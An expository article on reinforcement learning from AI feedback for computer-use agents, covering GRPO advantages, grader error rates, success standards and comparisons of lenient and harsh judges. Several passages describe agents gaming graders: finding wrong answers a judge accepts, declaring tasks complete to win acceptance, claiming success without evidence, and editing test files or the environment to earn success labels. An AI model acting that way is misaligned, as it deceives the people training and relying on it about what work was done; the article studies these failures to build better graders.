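# Lenient and harsh graders in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how errors in success labels shape the agents trained on them

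## How a grader's verdict trains an agent

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains an AI model on judgements from another AI model instead of from people. Developers now use it to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by doing things like clicking through a website, operating a phone or desktop computer, or writing and running code. The agent attempts a task, a grader labels the attempt a success or a failure, and training makes the agent more likely to behave as it did in the attempts labelled successes. The grader may be a language or vision model prompted to act as a judge, a trained reward model, or a program such as a test suite. All of these make mistakes. A lenient grader accepts many failed attempts, and a harsh one rejects many successful ones. The agent has no other information about how it did, so each mistake changes the agent.

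### From a task to a label

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a page, and produces an action, such as a click at given coordinates or a typed phrase. The full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and final answer, is called a trajectory, or run. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, puts typical runs at 50 to 200 steps. The reward is usually 1 at the end if the agent completed the task, and 0 at every step before that.

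A judge prompt in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) shows a typical way to produce that final number. The judge model receives the task and the last five screenshots of the run, and returns SUCCESS or FAIL, the only label used to train the agent. It also returns a progress score between 0 and 1, which the developers use only as a consistency check. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) give their judge only the instruction and the final screenshot, not the agent's actions or reasoning.

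Such a label is an estimate of true success, meaning the verdict that careful human judgement or a trusted check would give under a stated standard. (The standard is itself a choice, and people can reasonably disagree about it.)

### How models came to do the grading

AI feedback began with comparisons between short texts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model two responses to the same prompt and asked which better fitted a written principle. They trained a preference model on those choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its score as the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2023 variant that skips the preference model and has a language model score responses directly during training.

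Verdicts on whole runs followed soon after. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced evaluators for web and phone runs, and their verdicts agreed with trusted metrics in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. In *DigiRL* (2024), a phone agent learned online from a vision-language model's verdicts and reached 67.2% success, compared with 38.5% for the best earlier agent. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used no answer key. The judge saw a puzzle or integral along with a proposed solution, and its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" was the reward.

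The main reason for the change was the amount of human work that labelling takes. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 800 hours of human work on a labelled set of 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes for each run in the finished set. Three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers examined the runs on which the three disagreed. They estimate that evaluation, data selection and training need millions of verdicts.

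Hand-written checks take little compute to run but a lot of work to write and maintain. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three faults. A rule cannot list every valid outcome, especially for an open-ended instruction such as "draw a picture". A rule that reads an application's internal state needs separate code for each application, and new versions break that code. Stored answers become outdated, for example when a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. A rule and a model judge disagreed on 71 of about 1,000 runs, and people who re-checked those runs blind agreed more often with the judge.

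Wan and colleagues also trained agents on both kinds of reward. Across two base models and three groups of desktop tasks, agents trained with their judge succeeded on 3.3 percentage points more of the held-out tasks than agents trained with the rules, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Agents trained with two other judges in the same comparison did about two points worse than those trained with the rules. Wan and colleagues' judge also gave graded scores for the run and its steps, rather than only a 0 or 1. So a model can replace a program as the source of reward, but the choice of model matters, and developers still use programs where it is practical to write them.

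### The update, step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for turning labels into training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps. The current agent attempts the same task several times, giving a group of $G$ runs. The grader gives each run a reward $r_i$, here 1 or 0. The method then computes each run's advantage, which measures how much better the run scored than its group:

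$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation (implementations add a tiny constant below the line to avoid division by zero). In the last step the method adjusts the agent's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent produces run $y_i$ on task $x$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that run more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Practical versions add limits on how far one update can move the model.

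With 0/1 labels, the advantages depend only on $q$, the share of the group that the grader accepts. An accepted run gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a rejected run gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, so an accepted run's advantage is larger when acceptance is rare. Subtracting the mean already has this effect, since an accepted run would get $1-q$ without the division by the standard deviation. The division strengthens the effect because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it enlarges the advantages on questions where the answers vary little in correctness. With one acceptance in eight, it raises the accepted run's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65.

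Each run gets a single advantage. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses a relative of GRPO with the same advantage formula. It applies the run's advantage to all the text the model generates, both reasoning and actions, and uses screenshots and instructions only as context. A mistake at step 12 that the agent reversed at step 20 therefore gets the same credit as the click that finished the task. According to *TRACE* (2026), an end-of-run reward can rank a successful run above failed ones but cannot separate useful tool calls from harmful ones within the same run.

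Learning works anyway because useful steps turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so over many groups they gain credit on balance. But one wrong label reverses the credit for a hundred or more steps at once. Some newer methods assign credit more finely. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews one that compares different actions taken from the same state in different runs. That method still scores each action by the rewards that came afterwards, so a wrong final label distorts those scores too.

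### One group of eight

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and truly succeeds twice. With correct labels, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The table gives the advantages when the grader makes a single mistake.

| Labels | True successes, accepted | Failed run, accepted | True success, rejected | Failed runs, rejected |
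|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 (two runs) | none | none | −0.58 (six runs) |
| One false positive | +1.29 (two runs) | +1.29 | none | −0.77 (five runs) |
| One false negative | +2.65 (one run) | none | −0.38 | −0.38 (six runs) |
| All accepted or all rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A false positive is a failed run that the grader labels a success. In the second row, it is encouraged as much as each real success, so a third of the group's encouragement goes to a failure and each real success gets less than it should. A false negative is a successful run that the grader labels a failure. In the third row, the update mildly discourages everything the agent did in that run and encourages the remaining success more strongly.

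Within this one group, the two mistakes have effects of similar size. Marking a failed run as a success raises its advantage by 1.87 (from −0.58 to +1.29), and marking a successful run as a failure lowers its advantage by 2.11 (from +1.73 to −0.38). Any large difference in their effects must come from what happens over many updates and from which runs the grader tends to get wrong.

The last row matters because when every run in a group has the same label, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. If a task is too hard for the agent and all eight runs fail, correct labels therefore leave the agent unchanged. A single false positive gives the mislabeled run an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the group has no true success to reinforce as well. In a group with only one true success, a single false negative makes all the labels the same,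 so the agent learns nothing from that success.

### Measures of error

To measure a grader, someone has to compare its labels with trusted ones on the same runs. The comparison sorts the runs into a two-by-two confusion table. Here is one for 1,000 runs of which 5% truly succeed, with a grader that accepts every success and 10% of the failures:

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed |
|---|---|---|
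| Grader accepts | 50 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) |
| Grader rejects | 0 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

The grader gives 145 rewards, and 95 of them, about two thirds, go to failures. It still looks like a good grader by most standards. Failures outnumber successes 19 to 1, so wrongly rewarding even a small share of them can produce more rewards for failure than for success. The next table defines the usual measures and shows which of them reveal the problem. The last column is for the same grader if half of the runs succeeded.

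| Measure | Definition | 5% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | share of failed runs accepted | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | share of successful runs rejected | 0% | 0% |
| Recall | share of successful runs accepted | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 34% | 91% |
| Accuracy | share of all labels that are correct | 90.5% | 95% |
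| Youden's J | 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond chance | 0.47 | 0.90 |

Youden's J is the rate at which a grader accepts successes minus the rate at which it accepts failures. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Rad and colleagues point out that a negative J means the labels are misleading, because failures earn rewards more often than successes do. Their equation for the speed of learning is based on J. Cohen's kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the grader and the trusted labels agree, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labels a run "success". Kappa equals J when half the runs succeed, but as successes become rare, kappa falls while J stays the same.

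Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for training. In the 5% case, a grader that rejects everything would be 95% accurate, better than the grader in the table, but the agent would learn nothing from it.

Measurements of real graders show this effect. In *VeriCUA* (2026), one kind of vision-language judge had a false-positive rate of 27.9% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and 24.8% on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. Its precision was 68.2% on OSWorld and 42.9% on ScienceBoard. Lower recall caused part of the drop, but most of it came from the agents succeeding less often. The published rates imply that they succeeded on about 44% of the OSWorld runs and 24% of the ScienceBoard runs. Other graders also exceed the 10% false-positive rate in the worked example. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 22% or more for one existing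 grader of web agents and 45% or more for another.

Training can still work when the grader's precision is low. In the 5% case, a successful run earns a reward every time and a failed run only one time in ten, so if the mistakes fall on failed runs at random, succeeding still earns more reward on average. Precision also rises as the agent improves, even if the grader stays the same.

When successes are rare, a lenient grader also distorts the choice of tasks. Before training, the Qwen-CUA developers ran eight attempts at each candidate task and kept the tasks on which some but not all attempts succeeded, as judged by a program that checks the final state of the machine. With a grader that independently accepted each failed attempt with 10% probability, a task the agent cannot do would still show at least one "success" in eight attempts 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸) and pass the filter.

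### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two graders with identical error rates can train very different agents, because it also matters which runs each grader gets wrong. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the run truly succeeded. It is systematic if its chance depends on some feature of the task or the run, such as the format of an answer or whether it contains a certain word. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction in a study of arithmetic tasks. It notes that random error rates stay constant throughout training, while systematic ones can drift because the agent may learn to produce or avoid the feature.

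A grader that rejects correct answers in one notation makes systematic false negatives, which the agent can avoid by using another notation. Systematic false positives reward the agent for producing more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies mostly on mathematics and code, calls such an error exploitable when the agent can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on the agent as well as the grader, so a phrase that would fool the grader every time does no harm if the agent never writes it. A wrong entry in an answer key is also systematic, but it rewards one wrong answer to one task and gives the agent no trick to use elsewhere.

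Simonds and colleagues saw an exploitable error emerge while training an agent on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They tried four prompts for the judge and compared its verdicts with an exact check. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly every wrong answer under every prompt, so a test on those answers would have passed all four prompts. Later, under all but the most explicit prompt, the agent found wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from true performance.

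Computer-use tasks lack the short answers and exact check that Countdown has. An obvious candidate for a trigger in these tasks is the closing message in which the agent declares the task complete. Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to accept failed runs that end this way. In interviews about training environments, people told Epoch AI, a research institute, that models find ways to game graders and that preventing this takes many rounds of revision.

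### Where the errors come from

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter training. The first is the task and its reference answer. Instructions can be ambiguous, and answer keys can be wrong or out of date, such as a key that still names a former chief executive. Improving the grader's reasoning does not correct a wrong key. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

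Errors also arise when software extracts the answer from the run and prepares it for comparison. A checker that matches text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. For an agent that operates a screen, similar errors can arise when selecting the evidence to give the judge. If the judge receives only the last five screenshots and the agent deleted the wrong file early in the run, the judge is unlikely to detect the mistake.

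The grader itself can also make mistakes. A test suite may omit the case on which a program fails, and a judge may misread or overlook a screen. Wan and colleagues always gave a judge the decisive screenshot and added other screenshots from the same run around it. The judge's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell as the number of added screenshots grew. Meaningless images of the same length did not have this effect, so the drop came from the related content of the other screenshots rather than the length of the input.

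Finally, a label can be wrong because of what the agent has access to. An agent that can edit its test files or change the environment the grader inspects can get a success label without doing the task, however carefully the grader checks.

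## What counts as success in an agent's task

All the error rates above compare a label with true success, so they depend on what the developers mean by success. A label can be wrong because the standard is wrong, or because the grader applies a good standard but misjudges the run. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with the labels that six experts gave to 1,302 runs by web agents, and it includes an example of each error. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence ending in "Acadia National Park", and the checking program rejected the answer because it accepts only those three words. Another task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but a judge accepted the run, stating that the agent had bought the cereal.

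The program was right about what the agent did but applied a bad standard to it. The judge's standard was sensible, since the user wanted a purchase, but the judge was wrong about what had happened. A stronger judge might correct the label in the cereal example. A more reliable program would not help in the park example, because even a perfectly reliable one would reject the same answer every time.

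### Outcome labels and process scores

Even sensible standards can give opposite labels for the same run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes the Universal Verifier, a grader for web agents that researchers at Microsoft and the company Browserbase built, which judges every run in two ways. Its outcome label is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Its process score measures how well the agent carried out each part of the task under the conditions it met. The score comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the task, each worth some number of points:

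$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e_i}{\sum_{i \in A} m_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply to the run, $e_i$ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is the number available. The developers count a score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no label.

An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The developers argue that a reward which mixes process and outcome is too lenient when it credits apparent effort that left the user with nothing, and too harsh when it penalises the agent for something outside its control.

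The choice of standard makes a large difference. On 597 runs by a GPT-5 agent on a set of web tasks called WebTailBench, the Universal Verifier counted 63.5% as successes by process and 39.9% by outcome. If both sets of labels are right, a grader that applied the process standard without a single mistake would still accept at least 39% of the runs that failed by outcome. Anyone who wanted outcome labels would call it very lenient. A flawless outcome grader would reject at least 37% of the runs that succeeded by process, and would look harsh to anyone who wanted process labels. In five other combinations of agent and task set, the gap between the two success rates was between 8 and 16 percentage points. (Login walls and similar obstacles need not explain the whole gap, because a run can lose a few points, stay above 0.8 and still end with a wrong answer.)

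To score the process, the grader has to decide which failures to hold against the agent. The developers treat these as uncontrollable, and the agent loses no process points for them:

- The site blocks the agent, for example with a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated visitors) or a login page for which it has no password.
- The product, business or service does not exist or no longer exists.
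- The item is out of stock, or there are no reservations on the date.
- No search result meets all the conditions.

They treat these as controllable, and the agent does lose points:

- It chooses the wrong product, place, person or service.
- It reasons incorrectly about the task.
- It invents information or claims success without evidence.
- It gives up after a single failed attempt.
- It skips a required step or ignores a filter that would have helped.

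The two lists can conflict. An agent that clearly reports a blocker gets full process credit even if it tries no alternative, yet giving up too early is listed as an avoidable mistake. If the agent finds another source and delivers a correct result, the run succeeds by both standards, but the developers count switching sources without telling the user as an error. Each task's rubric therefore has to specify how many attempts are enough and what the agent must tell the user.

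A failure label on a blocked run is correct under the outcome standard, but it may reflect luck. If a login wall stops every attempt at a task, the agent learns nothing from those attempts. If a CAPTCHA appears in only some of the attempts, training discourages what the agent did in the blocked runs, even if it did the same in the successful ones. A process score avoids that penalty but also rewards runs that gave the user nothing.

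### Hard cases

Sun and colleagues instruct their judges to fail any run that an external obstacle, such as a login wall, persistently blocks, even if the agent behaved sensibly. They also removed runs with persistent blocks before people labelled the rest, so that failures in their data would reflect the agent and not the website. Removing such runs, instead of rewarding or penalising them, suits training as well as testing.

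When an item is out of stock, success depends mostly on how the user worded the instruction. If the user asked for one particular product and the shop has none, the Universal Verifier gives an agent that reports this full credit for process but fails it on outcome. If the user asked for organic blueberries or, failing that, ordinary ones, an agent that buys ordinary ones has completed the task. An agent that buys a substitute without permission fails on outcome, however similar the product is.

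Sun and colleagues label a correct answer a failure if the agent recalled or guessed it without checking it. Their rule requires the agent to find or verify facts such as names, dates and prices through the environment. This is stricter than judging only the outcome, since a user who looked only at the answer would be satisfied. There is a good argument for the stricter rule in training, because rewarding a lucky guess encourages guessing in general, including on tasks where the guess will be wrong.

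The Universal Verifier has similar rules. It fails an agent that states a price found in no screenshot, or that names a conference's top hockey team after checking only one of its divisions. But the developers had an AI agent revise the verifier's prompts, and one of the revisions it kept treats inferences from common knowledge as minor. An agent that states a well-known fact without looking it up could therefore pass under the revised prompts but fail under Sun and colleagues' rule.

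If an agent buys a warranty along with the product the user asked for, the Universal Verifier fails the run on outcome, on the assumption that the user would not forgive the extra purchase. It also deducts process points according to how serious the purchase is. Because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked, the verifier makes a separate pass over the run to look for such side effects.

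Other standards separate side effects from success. Lù and colleagues would flag an agent for side effects if it bought several irrelevant products when the user wanted one, whether or not the task succeeded. Sun and colleagues rate successful runs for "alignment" as 0, 0.5 or 1. A run can score 0 and still be a success, for example if the agent deletes mail that the user only asked it to read. They removed the one run in their data that scored 0, as a safety concern. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, instruct their judge that actions after a task is complete do not cancel the success unless they undo it. If a developer used only the success label from any of these three standards as the reward, an unwanted warranty would not lower the agent's reward.

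The Universal Verifier's developers assume that most users would not mind if an agent reported a price of $5.95 as $6. Users would presumably mind if the task were to find the cheaper of two items priced at $5.95 and $6, so no fixed tolerance works for every task. Early versions of the verifier failed many runs over trivial points, such as not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit. The developer revising it added a general rule to separate nitpicks from critical failures, and says that such rules greatly increased agreement with human labels.

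An instruction to "buy" something can also be read as either completing the purchase or stopping just before payment. When the task was to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, the Universal Verifier's rubric gave credit for progress up to the point of payment but not beyond it, since the agent should not spend money without explicit permission. Lù and colleagues counted the cereal run as a failure because the agent had not bought the cereal. An agent that stopped at the payment page could therefore pass under the Universal Verifier's rubric and fail under theirs.

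### How rubrics go wrong

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the instruction. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, then examines the most relevant screenshots for each one. It scores the rubric twice, first from the text of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores can expose an unfounded claim by the agent. The verifier then searches for side effects before issuing the outcome label and a diagnosis of where the run failed. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. The developers informally estimate that better rubrics alone account for about half of the gain in agreement with human labels.

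A common fault in model-written rubrics is a requirement that the task doesn't include. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then to find songs by any of the performers on Spotify. The table shows how an early rubric and a revised one scored the same run.

| Criterion | Early rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event details | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | none |
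| Link to the event | 0/1 | none |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Search for an artist on Spotify | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Choice of songs | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | none |
| Total | 5/9 = 0.56 (failure) | 5/6 = 0.83 (success) |

The rubric included criteria for ticket information and links, which the user had not asked for. Each invented criterion raises the points available but not the points earned, so the agent is marked as failing a task it completed. The fix was to tell the model that writes the rubric to include only what the task requires and never to grade information the user did not request.

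Another fault is to penalize the agent several times for one early error. In one task, the agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and report the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth. A rubric with dependent criteria would deduct points for both the name and the net worth. The Universal Verifier instead scores each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably given the information it had at that step, so the agent loses points only for the name. The outcome is still a failure, because the user gets the wrong person's net worth. Scoring the criteria independently makes the process score fairer, but a useless answer can still get a relatively high score, which is a reason to keep the outcome label separate.

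Both of those faults make a grader harsh, but writing the criteria after seeing the run can make it lenient. In early versions of the verifier, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run. The model tended to write easy criteria that the agent had already met, or to fit the criteria to what the agent had done instead of what the user wanted. The developers split the work into two steps, and the model now writes the rubric without seeing the run.

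This fix creates another difficulty, because the people writing a rubric in advance cannot know what the agent will find. The developers handle this with conditional criteria. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi on given dates, or a statement that there were no flights. Four of the 13 points were for the price, on the condition that a direct flight existed. One did, and the agent scored 10 out of 13. If there had been no direct flights, those four points would have been removed from both the earned and the available totals, so the agent would not have lost points for leaving out the price.

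### How far people agree

Researchers usually check a grader against human labels, but people also disagree about whether a run succeeded. The table shows the share of runs on which two people gave the same verdict before discussing them.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement between two people | Error rate per person, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Success of web runs | 89.3% | 6% |
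| Wang and colleagues | Success of phone runs | 88.4% | 6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Success of web, phone and desktop runs | 83.3% | 9% |
| *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* | Outcome of web runs | 79.6% | 12% |
| *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* | Process of web runs | 72.8% | 16% |

The figures in the last column hold if a true label exists and each person gets it wrong independently with probability $e$. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Agreement of 88.4% gives an $e$ of about 6%, so each person mislabels about 6% of runs, although the two disagree on about one run in nine.

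These figures are not strictly comparable. The 89.3% covers only one agent's runs on one set of tasks, WebArena. Sun and colleagues measured agreement after other annotators had screened out ambiguous instructions, which cut about 1,500 candidates to about 800. People still agreed less often than in the two studies above theirs in the table. Some of their runs last 100 steps, which may make them harder to judge. In the one study that measured both, people agreed less about process than about outcome, so although the process standard may be fairer to agents, it is harder to apply consistently.

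A team can agree closely on a standard that is wrong or that another team would not share. The Universal Verifier's developers had one expert review 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had passed, all of which had ended within the step limit. The expert rejected 8, or 27%. (The developers call this a false-positive rate, but it is 1 minus the precision of the original labels, because all 30 runs had been passed.) If the annotators made independent mistakes at the 6% rate in the table, a sample like this would contain about two wrongly passed runs, not eight. So either the annotators tended to overlook the same things, or the expert applied a stricter standard.

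The one published example looks like an oversight. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample had only 30 runs, so the expert could reject anywhere from about 14% to 44% of the runs in a larger sample. It included no runs that the annotators had failed, so it cannot show how often the expert would have passed such runs.

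A deeper objection is that some tasks may not have a true label at all. Suppose a user asks where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place and the agent leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City, or a user asks for a table through one booking site and the agent books it through another. Reasonable users could disagree about whether either counts as a success, so a grader that disagrees with the annotator has not clearly made a mistake. The Universal Verifier's developers assume that the user's main intent is what counts, so a table booked through the other site is a success unless the user says otherwise. This makes the labels consistent, but it does not show that most users would agree with them.

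Wang and colleagues tested five judging methods with two models, and on 22 of the 931 runs at least four of the five methods were wrong with both models. They suggest that these runs are ambiguous, but the judges could also be making the same mistake. In 17 of the 22, they accepted a run that people had failed, and Wang and colleagues found elsewhere that both models tend to accept a run because its screens look right.

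Much of the disagreement between people also seems to come from missed details. When the Universal Verifier's annotators read its reasoning, they changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one case, the agent had found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Some of these annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but at least that case was an oversight with a clear answer. A stated standard settles other cases, such as whether an unrequested purchase counts as failure. Even ambiguous instructions can have a right response. The Universal Verifier counts asking the user for the missing information as a success.

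The objection therefore holds for the minority of tasks on which careful people still disagree after seeing the same evidence and accepting the same standard. A 0 or 1 for such a task is arbitrary, and the simplest remedy is to leave the task out of both training and the measurement of graders. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they discarded 109 of 1,128 runs with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label. Human error also limits how precisely a grader can be measured. If one person's labels are wrong on 6% of runs, a perfect grader would appear to be wrong on those same runs.

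## How often graders of agents err, and in which direction

Most of the language and vision models that developers prompt as judges are lenient, meaning they accept failed runs more often than they reject successful ones. Programs that compare an agent's answer with a stored one tend to be harsh. Changing the model or rewording the prompt can turn a lenient judge into a harsh one. The main evidence comes from five studies that compare graders' verdicts with human labels on the same runs. One is *CUARewardBench* (2025), in which Tencent's Youtu-Agent team tested judges on desktop runs.

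| Study | Labelled runs | Graders compared |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 web runs by four agents | 12 judges and the task sets' own checking programs |
| *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* | 140 and 106 web runs by one agent | three graders, two of them with two models each |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone runs by four agents | 30 judges (six methods, each with five models) |
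| Sun and colleagues | 1,019 web, phone and desktop runs by agents from four model families | 27 models with one prompt |
| *CUARewardBench* | 272 desktop runs by seven agents | seven models, most of them with two prompts |

### Most judges are lenient

Sun and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They gave 27 models the same prompt, along with the last five screenshots of each run and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. On average, the models accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. Only four (GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) had a higher false-negative rate than false-positive rate. The table shows eight of the 27.

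| Judge | False positives, all runs | False negatives, all runs | False positives, hard runs | False negatives, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.4% | 4.8% | 56.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
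| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |

The hard runs are a subset of 284, mostly runs on which the human annotators initially disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, had the highest accuracy on both sets, at 89.7% and 69.7%. A grader that rejected every hard run would also have 69.7% accuracy, because that share of them failed. Sun and colleagues chose these runs for their difficulty, so the rates in the last two columns are higher than a developer should expect on ordinary runs. They do show that difficulty increases a judge's existing lean toward leniency or harshness. On the hard runs, GPT-4o accepted 52 percentage points more of the failures but rejected only 6 points more of the successes, while GPT-5.2 had its larger increase in rejected successes.

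Older judges also tend to be too lenient on web runs. Of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page had the highest precision, 69.8%, with 83.1% recall. NNetNav, in which one model summarises how each page changed and a Llama 3.3 judge rates the summary, had the lowest precision, 52.5%. Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, but for one of the task sets, WebArena, the published figures are enough to work out the error rates. Experts passed 119 of the 310 WebArena runs. The GPT-4o judge accepted 151, including about 106 of those 119, so it accepted about 24% of the failures and rejected about 11% of the successes.

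The judges' true precision may be even lower than those figures, because the Universal Verifier developers' review of 30 runs suggests that Lù and colleagues' annotators were too generous.

The most accurate judges are expensive to train with. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run of 200 updates needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. Cheaper models are usually more lenient, but training can make them stricter. Qwen3.5-9B accepted 40.1% of failed runs and rejected 1.1% of successful ones. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 97,000 examples on which several strong judges agreed, followed by a short second stage of reinforcement learning that concentrated on failed runs that looked like successes. The resulting judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, accepted 14.0% of the failures and rejected 13.4% of the successes, and would cost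 about $68 for the same number of verdicts.

### The same judge can lean either way

Replacing the model inside a judge can change whether it errs more towards leniency or harshness. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares the Universal Verifier with two earlier graders of web agents. The WebVoyager judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and uses them along with the actions. The Universal Verifier's developers ran both earlier graders with their original models and again with GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier also uses. All the graded runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. The rates in the table are for outcome labels.

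| Grader and model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

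On the 140 runs, the stronger model cut the WebVoyager judge's false-positive rate from 0.45 to 0.10 but raised its false-negative rate from 0.24 to 0.44. A developer who looked only at false positives would miss that the judge now rejected nearly half of the successful runs. Youden's J rose from 0.31 to 0.46, so the judge became more informative overall. In WebJudge, the same change lowered J from 0.45 to 0.36 because the false-negative rate rose by more than the false-positive rate fell.

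The harshness seems specific to GPT-5.2 rather than common to stronger models. GPT-5.2 was also the harshest of the 27 models Sun and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues measured its precision at 93.7% and its recall at 75.6% on 205 phone runs, so it rejected about a quarter of the successes there too. GPT-5.5, a later and more accurate model, rejected only 8.2% of the successes in Sun and colleagues' test.

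The Universal Verifier had the highest J on both sets, but it is a harsh grader, since it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Its false-positive rate of 0.01 on the 140 runs is a best case, because the developers used those runs to improve the verifier and their in-house annotators labelled them by the guidelines it follows. The 106 runs are a fairer test, with labels from outside annotators, but the published rates imply that only about 17 of them succeeded. So one more or one fewer rejected success would change a false-negative rate by about six percentage points.

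The verifier's measured harshness also depends on whether annotators have seen its reasoning. In a separate comparison on the 106 runs, its false-negative rate was 0.62 against annotators' verdicts before they saw the reasoning and 0.35 against their verdicts afterwards.

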